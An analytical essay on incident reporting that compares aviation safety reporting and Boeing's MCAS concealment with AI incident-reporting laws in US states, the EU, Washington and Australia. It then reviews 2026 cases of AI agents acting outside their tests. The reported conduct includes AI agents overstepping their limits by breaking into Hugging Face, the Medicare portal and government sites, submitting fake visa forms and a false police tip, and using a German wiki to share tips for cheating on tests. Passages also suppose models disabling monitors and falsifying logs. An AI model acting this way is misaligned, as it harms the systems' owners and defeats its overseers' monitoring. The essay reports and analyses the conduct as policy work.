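These figures are a poor guide to how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. When they rose again, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture" (AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). NASA may well be right, but the count would also rise if pilots made more mistakes.

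Immunity also affects which events people report. In AVweb's *NASA Forms*, a pilot recalls an instructor warning colleagues to have their NASA forms ready because a local control tower was reporting roughly one pilot a week. The writer had once nearly entered that tower's airspace without permission, because the controller had his radio turned down and didn't answer. He didn't file a form, though he later thought he should have. Pilots have a much stronger reason to report a mistake that somebody else has seen than a near miss that only they know about.

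NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* page that it does not verify the reports. According to an old InvestigateWest article, NASA fully processed about 20% of them, and funding had been flat since 1997. From 2014 to 2023, NASA issued more than 1,500 alerts, roughly one for every 600 reports. Many of the hazards might otherwise have remained known only to the crews who encountered them.

### What Boeing withheld about MCAS

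Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, and MCAS forced the aircraft into dives that the pilots could not counteract, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020).

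Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make, then extended it to much lower speeds. Nobody at Boeing told Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, about the change, and he discovered it in a simulator in November 2016. He told a colleague in a message that he had unknowingly misled the regulators. Whether Forkner and his colleague concealed the change depends on what they did once they knew about it.

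The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much extra training a 737 pilot needed before flying the MAX. In January 2017 a Boeing employee emailed the group about its draft report: "Delete MCAS, recall we decided we weren't going to cover it" (Justice Department (2021)). Boeing later admitted that it had deceived the group, through two of its technical pilots, about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

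The group therefore set the training using incomplete and inaccurate information. By its own estimate, Boeing saved $243.6 million because pilots did not need full-flight simulator sessions. A judge later ruled that the people killed in the crashes were victims of Boeing's crime. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented the crashes. But training would not have fixed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, so the withheld information was only one of several causes.

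Other Boeing employees did disclose MCAS's wider role to the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. Another FAA office made a decision without that information. If the two offices had shared what they knew, the deception might have failed.

Accounts differ on how far up Boeing the blame goes. In a statement quoted by Inside Defense, the company blamed two former employees for their "intentional failure to inform" the FAA group. The Justice Department agreed that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. However, the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, criticises "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management".

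The committee has the stronger case, because the two pilots' conduct does not explain everything Boeing withheld. In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that a cockpit alert, meant to show when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing judged that the fault did not affect safety, much as GM's staff had with stalling cars, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, more than a year after finding it.

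### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA relies on manufacturers to check much of their own work. Under a delegation program, Boeing employees called authorised representatives help certify that designs meet FAA rules. The FAA gains expertise it would struggle to hire, but Boeing pays the representatives and decides their promotions.

The House committee found several cases in which authorised representatives failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. It also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the outcome catastrophic. The official assumption was that a pilot would respond within four seconds, and Boeing apparently never gave the FAA the simulator result.

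Delegation left the FAA with fewer independent people examining MCAS, so it was less likely to find out what Boeing's tests had shown. Delegation does not explain how Boeing deceived the training group, because that group made its own decision. Foreign regulators relied on the FAA's work, although several grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

Pressure on these employees seems to have continued after the crashes. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations and for interfering with safety officials' independence, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

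### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing's bill came to just over $2.5 billion:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion |
| Compensation to victims' families | $500 million |
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million |

The fine was exactly what Boeing had saved on simulator training, and the lowest amount in a range that went up to $487.2 million. If Boeing had a 30% chance of being caught, the fine would have had to exceed $812 million to outweigh the saving. The compensation was much larger than the fine, but Boeing owed it because the aircraft had crashed and airlines had grounded their fleets, so an employee who expected no crash would have had no reason to take it into account.

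Boeing received no credit for voluntary disclosure because it did not come forward in time. It received partial credit for cooperation, although its response "frustrated" the investigation for the first six months.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to end, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

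In 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under a new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company at trial, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal did not secure the accountability that public safety required.

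The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the families' challenge in March 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), and refused to rehear it in May, according to Curley (2026), *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. A jury had acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. No court has therefore convicted Boeing or any individual of the deception the company admitted.

### Whether AI testing is more like flying or designing an aircraft

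Pilots report their mistakes partly because other people are watching. When a pilot enters the wrong airspace, a controller sees it on radar, the co-pilot knows, and other crews may hear it on the radio. The pilot can't count on keeping it secret, and he has immunity if he reports it.

Far fewer people see an aircraft maker's test results. Nobody outside Boeing could have known about the test pilot's 10 seconds unless the company or one of its employees told them. NASA's system was unlikely to receive such a report. Pilots sent 69% of its reports in February 2026, and its breakdown by occupation has no separate entry for people who design aircraft. Anyone can file a report, including a Boeing engineer, but the immunity covers FAA penalties, and an engineer who reports a design problem has more to fear from his employer.

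A frontier developer's internal testing is much more like designing an aircraft. The developer builds the model, chooses the tests and keeps the logs. If a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, or an agent breaks its limits inside the company's own network, outsiders see no sign of it. An agent that enters someone else's computer leaves traces there, though Australia missed them in the Medicare case.

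AI developers have even less outside scrutiny than Boeing in one respect, because no US agency has to approve a model before its developer trains it or tests it internally. Airlines could not fly the MAX until the FAA had certified it, so officials had to ask how its flight controls worked, and Boeing risked prosecution if it deceived them. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during training or internal testing, when no official was due to ask about the model. Protected reporting could help, but it would have to shield employees from the developer as well as from the government.

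## What AI developers are legally required to report

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report certain incidents to officials. The state laws cover so few kinds of incidents that a developer can discover a break-in by one of its AI agents and have no duty to tell anyone.

California acted first, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take most of their wording from its law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines.

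| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
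| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

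The three states' reporting rules apply to every frontier developer, but the states fine only companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer could therefore break the rules without risking the fine.

The EU's maximum is far larger, at 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. In the earlier example, where a company had a 30% chance of exposure, reporting was cheaper than silence only if the sanction exceeded about $87 million. The EU's maximum is above that for any developer with a turnover of more than $2.9 billion, though the Commission doesn't have to impose it.

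### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use the same four-part definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, "that results in death or bodily injury". (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.)
2. Harm that happens because a "catastrophic risk" has become reality.
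3. A developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if somebody dies or is hurt as a result.
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user.

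Under the injury requirement, a developer has to report an incident in which an agent gets out of control in a hospital's scheduling system and a patient breaks a wrist as a result. It doesn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of its best model, because nobody has been hurt yet. The duty might arise months later, when someone uses the stolen model to hurt a person, but by then the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

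The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap, because it applies only when a critical safety incident creates "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A theft that has not yet injured anyone is not a critical safety incident under the first part of the definition, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply, even if the thieves are obviously about to use the model in an attack.

Large financial losses can also go unreported. Suppose an agent steals $900 million by itself, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. The law's wording allows a lawyer to argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the loss is below $1 billion. It also allows the state to reply that the agent created a foreseeable risk of a larger loss, and that the $900 million was harm resulting from that risk.

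California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting requirement for companies. The whistleblower definition, which helps decide which employees the law protects, includes weight theft that causes only "damage to, or loss of, property", a case the reporting definition leaves out.

New York also dropped a broader reporting trigger. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 required a report within 72 hours of a "safety incident", according to the National Law Review. The term covered known cases of critical harm and some events that gave evidence of an increased risk of such harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Governor Kathy Hochul then signed an amendment that aligned key definitions with California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

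The fourth part of the definition is the only one that can apply before anybody is harmed, and it depends heavily on the developer's judgement. Suppose a model disables a monitor during ordinary work, and the company's analysts raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The estimated risk has doubled but is still small, and the statutes don't specify how large an increase must be to count as "material". The company decides first whether the increase qualifies, using evidence that only it has.

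The exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. It shouldn't apply, for example, if a developer is testing whether a model can hack and the model unexpectedly falsifies its own logs.

### When the deadline starts

The deadline for reporting a qualifying incident depends on what the company is supposed to have known. For example, analysts might learn on 1 March that a model has hidden its activity from the company's monitors, and an internal review might conclude on 21 March that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

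| | Deadline if the facts of 1 March are enough | Deadline if the conclusion of 21 March is needed |
|---|---|---|
| California | 16 March | 5 April |
| New York | 4 March | 24 March |
| Illinois | 4 March | 24 March |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A company that noticed an event on 1 March and finished reviewing it on 21 March could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the review ended. A prosecutor would answer that the company discovered the incident on 1 March and took three weeks to classify it.

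New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The more sensible reading is that the earlier of the two counts, though a developer might try to use the later one. Even on that reading, refusing to reach a determination wouldn't delay the deadline for long, because the facts alone can start the 72 hours. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

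A company in New York or Illinois therefore can't stay silent indefinitely by never deciding whether an incident occurred, but it can still delay reporting by not investigating. The reasonable belief has to be that a *critical safety incident* occurred, and a developer that never asks whether a model's deception increased catastrophic risk may never have the facts to support that belief. Unlike the EPA's guidance on chemicals, none of the three definitions lists specific findings, such as a disabled monitor, that a developer must report without further analysis.

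The definitions let companies lawfully withhold much more than the deadlines do. A company might delay a report by a few weeks by exploiting the word "determination", but it may never have to report an incident that hurts nobody.

### Other duties that could bring an incident to light

A large frontier developer must also send its state regulator a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. A summary could well include an agent that escaped its limits during internal work, although the law requires developers to summarize the risk assessment, not to list events.

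The three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith. This could apply to a developer that publicly describes its agents as contained when it knows they aren't, but it wouldn't apply to one that says nothing.

A large developer also has to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk and responds to critical safety incidents, and can be fined for not following it. If a framework promised to notify any government whose systems an agent had entered, breaking that promise might be illegal even where the reporting rule didn't apply, but a company could avoid that risk by promising less.

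From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit, the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors will check whether developers comply with the framework requirements, which include procedures for identifying incidents. They might well notice if a company's staff never escalate incidents, but they won't necessarily review each decision not to report.

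### The European Union

The AI Act's duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

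The EU definition is broader than the American one because a developer may have to report an incident even if it caused no injury or billion-dollar loss. The link between the model and the harm can also be indirect. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to incident reporting, treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and includes secondary effects. Under this test, an agent that corrupts a pharmacy's records could count as a cause of a patient's poisoning even though a pharmacist handed over the wrong drug.

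Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines for their first report:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The five-day rule matters most here because it covers stolen model weights, which the state laws do not cover.

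The Code also requires much more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must describe the chain of events, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause. They must update the report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final version within 60 days. They must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, which makes it harder for a company to avoid its reporting duty by not looking for incidents.

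However, companies don't have to sign the Code. They can show that they comply with the Act by other suitable means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For those companies, the statutory standard is only to report "without undue delay". Even signatories have some discretion, because the Code leaves open questions about the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

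The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts this principle will hold in practice. The principle also doesn't guarantee that a company that reports will escape punishment.

### The US federal government

Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents. In September 2026 Merken and Scarcella found that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if there is no data breach, consumer harm, effect on investors or industry-specific rule.

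Federal agencies can still act in some cases. The FTC could accuse a developer of deceiving consumers if it hid known security weaknesses while advertising its safeguards. The Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer-crime laws if it could argue that a company knowingly or recklessly let its AI system commit a crime. Both approaches punish misconduct after officials learn of it, so they do little to ensure that officials find out about incidents.

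By then, members of Congress had proposed a bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. The reporting bill would do more for early warning, because companies would have to report dangerous behaviour even if it had caused no damage.

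The White House acted on AI incident reporting before Congress did. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department about visa applications its model had submitted. The next day, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave Axios a statement on such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called notification and remediation a mandatory national security obligation. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

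Calling the order "mandatory" therefore overstates its legal basis. A federal agency can normally fine a company only if Congress has authorized it to, and a task force can't create that power in a press statement. Still, developers may obey because they want government contracts or fear a hostile administration. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order to report and fix "rogue behavior" as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

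The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

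They assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, to design a reporting system. Stan reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). This would cover far more than the states' definition.

On 4 November Michael promised to publish, within a week or two, all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The list could make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know the rules, but it can't impose duties that Congress hasn't created. Michael also said that without a framework the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could "kill the industry". He evidently hopes the task force's work will make legislation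 less likely.

Michael's system could become legally binding through state law. The three state laws let regulators accept a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document in place of their own reporting rule, if its requirements are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks state law.

New York would still receive a copy of each report, while California might receive nothing. Illinois would accept a federal scheme only if it also required independent audits.

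### Who gets the liability relief

On 12 November the White House task force discussed how to encourage companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy suppliers, to disclose cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. It has also advised regulators to be lenient with some companies. The title of Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* could suggest that these include AI developers.

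The relief from enforcement that the task force is encouraging does not cover AI developers unless they are themselves victims of an attack. Geller reports that the task force is encouraging agencies not to take enforcement action against companies that "experience" attacks in which AI overwhelms their defences, on the grounds that precautions that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough. CNA likewise describes the talks about relief for infrastructure companies separately from Michael's work on reporting standards for developers.

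If one of OpenAI's agents broke into a bank, the bank could therefore ask its regulator for leniency over its weak defences, but OpenAI could not ask for leniency over its agent. The advice only encourages agencies to be lenient, so it wouldn't stop customers from suing the bank. The companies it is meant to help may also soon lose the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December. The act shields some defensive monitoring from claims under wiretapping and surveillance rules.

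This relief does not change D, the developer's own loss from disclosing in the earlier model of a company's decision. But it could make developers more likely to report, because victims with less to fear are more likely to speak up, which raises the chance that a hidden incident comes out.

### Australia's planned law

OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach voluntarily, but late. On 10 November 2026, as part of its own review, the Australian government committed to making incident reporting mandatory, but this does not bind developers until parliament makes it law.

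Under Australia's law, an American company's report could go directly to the government whose systems the company's agent entered, without US federal, Californian or EU authorities having to pass it on. None of the other laws is designed to do this.

To cover a case like Medicare, the law would need to apply to unauthorised access to an Australian system even if nobody was hurt and the data was harmless, and to companies that train and test their models abroad. A law that copied California's definition would not have changed Australia's position in August. Enforcing the law against foreign companies would be harder than against domestic ones, but the large US developers have customers in Australia and would presumably rather report than lose them.

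### One break-in under every law

Suppose an American developer's agent enters a government portal in another country during internal testing. It injures nobody and accesses no personal data. The developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU's Code. On 12 August 2026, its security team works out what happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by that date at the latest. For comparison, suppose also that all the existing laws were already in effect.

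| Law | Is a report required? | If it were: recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services, 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Department of Financial Services, 15 August |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 15 August |
| EU AI Act and Code | Arguable | AI Office, 17 August |
| Task force statement of 9 October | Yes, but with no stated penalty | Federal government, without delay |
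| Australia's planned law | Depends on the trigger parliament chooses | An Australian authority, on a date parliament has yet to set |

The state laws don't cover the break-in either, for the same reason. Nobody died or was injured, nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, and the agent got past the portal's defences, not its developer's monitoring. *Deviant Machines* reached a similar conclusion about most of the incidents it examined under California's law. New York's abandoned 2025 version might have covered the break-in, because the agent acted without anyone asking it to, but only if the event was also evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

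Whether EU law requires a report is less clear. The intrusion doesn't seem to fit the Act's list of harms, but the Code's five-day rule expressly includes cyberattacks. The developer could argue that the breach wasn't "serious", since the portal held only aggregate figures. It could also point out that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission might answer that this exclusion doesn't cover an agent operating on the live internet. A cautious company would report the intrusion, though it would have a respectable legal argument for not doing so.

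The federal statement gives the clearest answer, but OpenAI told Australia about Medicare a month before the task force issued it.

These answers depend heavily on the facts. If the agent had altered its developer's logs to hide the break-in, the fourth part of the states' definition might apply. If it had disrupted a clinic and one patient had suffered an injury, the third part would apply. If it had caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the EU's deadline would fall to two days.

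Except under Australia's planned law, none of these reports would go to the affected government by default. The states' 24-hour rule could lead to a warning, because it requires the developer to alert an "appropriate" authority and doesn't limit the choice to American ones. If an agent were about to cause deaths in Sydney, that authority might well be the Australian police. But this rule, too, applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not cover an agent that has so far only entered a system.

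## AI models that acted outside their tests, and when governments were told

In 2026, AI models from at least four developers acted on other people's computer systems in ways the developers hadn't intended. Most of the models were in training or testing at the time. The law rarely required developers to report such events, so officials learned of them from the developers, the victims, outside researchers or the press.

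| Case | Event | Developer found it | First authority told | Public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July (told by Hugging Face) | 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, until at least June | Unclear | European Commission, date unclear | 4 September | The wiki's moderators, then outside researchers |
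| OpenAI: SEC and Census Bureau sites | Unclear | After July | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI, with details from Transluce |
| Apparently OpenAI: Education Department site | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 25 September | Transluce |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | None named | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | State Department, 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
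| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear; Google confirmed it after press reports |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September | Unclear |

("Unclear" marks details that public accounts leave open. The Medicare dates are in Canberra time.)

### Incidents the developers noticed late

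OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company detected it that week and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, according to an OpenAI technical report. The next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. For about five days, investigators had a complaint about a cyberattack and no way of knowing that the attack came from an American developer's test. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind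 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack and one more to tell the victim. The delay was mainly a failure of detection, but escalation also failed, because some staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to the technical report, a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face began.

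OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' actions were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that the model was its own, since Hugging Face did not know whose it was. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so the chance of exposure was high, and a company acting only in its own interest might have done the same.

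After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

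The earliest of these incidents happened in April, 85 to 114 days before Anthropic discovered it. Anthropic doesn't mention telling any authority before it published its account. That is a gap, but it isn't concealment, because anyone in government could read about the incidents six days after Anthropic found them.

Because Anthropic published so quickly, its first account was incomplete. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The models' instructions had said they had no internet access, when they did. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A government that read only the July post would have had the right dates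 but would have underestimated the danger. An early report therefore needs a follow-up, but that is a much smaller problem than having no early report.

Anthropic next widened its search to less serious cases and to tests where it had intended the model to have internet access. On 28 September it found that 72 days earlier, on 18 July, a model had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police nine days later. A spam filter had caught the tip before detectives saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

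The 81-day total is close to the 83 days in the Medicare case, but Anthropic was unaware of the event for far more of that time. Hoefer reports that police criticised both the detection and the reporting as late.

The visa applications probably took much longer to find. PJ Media, an opinionated outlet, reports that a State Department official said a model submitted 19 of the 20 forms in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Hoefer gives the months but not the year. If 2025 is right, Anthropic took about 13 months to find those 19, since the White House said the discovery came in late September 2026. The department did not process any of the applications.

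In one other case, a government body was running the test, so it could see the evidence without waiting for the developer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

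### Eighty-three days and then nine more

The Medicare break-in is the best documented of the 2026 cases because Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled the emails and messages about it on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request.

In the early hours of 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal. An early wire report, which KBIA carried, wrongly dated the break-in to 18 July. The corrected version, Associated Press' *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026), gives 18 June. The wrong date makes the delay look 30 days shorter than it was.

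OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to report it. Its email to Services Australia arrived at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff began checking the reported weakness on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline.

The Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September to ask what the agent had been doing. OpenAI therefore had staff in the country who could have phoned an official weeks earlier. Albanese called both the timing and the manner of the notice unacceptable, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

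The news also spread slowly within the Australian government. Services Australia planned to brief Gallagher's office at a "regular catchup" on 17 September, after which she asked for an urgent meeting. On 18 September one of her staff read that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and asked whether it might publish this one as well. According to a briefing document that day, the breach had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

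Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, Associated Press reports. Two days later Albanese spoke to Altman by telephone and then told reporters.

The tabled documents record only the Australian side, so they give no reason to call OpenAI's 29 days anything worse than delay.

### When Washington learned of each case

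There is no public evidence that OpenAI told the US government about its agent's break-in to Australia's Medicare system before Albanese announced it on 24 September. Information Age's account of the tabled documents does not mention Australian officials telling Washington either. The ASD works closely with its American counterpart, the NSA, so it may have told the NSA privately. If not, the US government may have learned of the break-in from Albanese's press conference in New York.

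Assuming Hugging Face complained to US law enforcement, American officials knew of the attack much sooner, by 16 July, and could have known whose agents were responsible by 21 July. OpenAI's announcement (2026) describes the company's work with Hugging Face, outside advisers and its own safety committee, but mentions no report to a federal agency.

In early September, OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on such incidents, according to Gizmodo. The company may well have told some federal agencies about its agents by then, but the statement doesn't name any or give dates.

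The earliest firm date on which a developer told a federal agency about its own model's unauthorised actions is 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each agency whose site its models had misused, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The White House said Anthropic called its task force on 9 October, the day the company published its report.

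So in the case that mattered most to a foreign government, the home government may have had nothing to pass on.

### The German wiki

The case closest to concealment did less damage than most of the others. OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone could edit, and used it as a message board to share tips for cheating on their tests. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents.

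A group called the Nightingale Collective published these findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes two pieces of evidence that OpenAI already knew about the agents' activity. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses connected with OpenAI came to the wiki, and the researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the allegation about executives, and did not disclose when it had learned of the episode.

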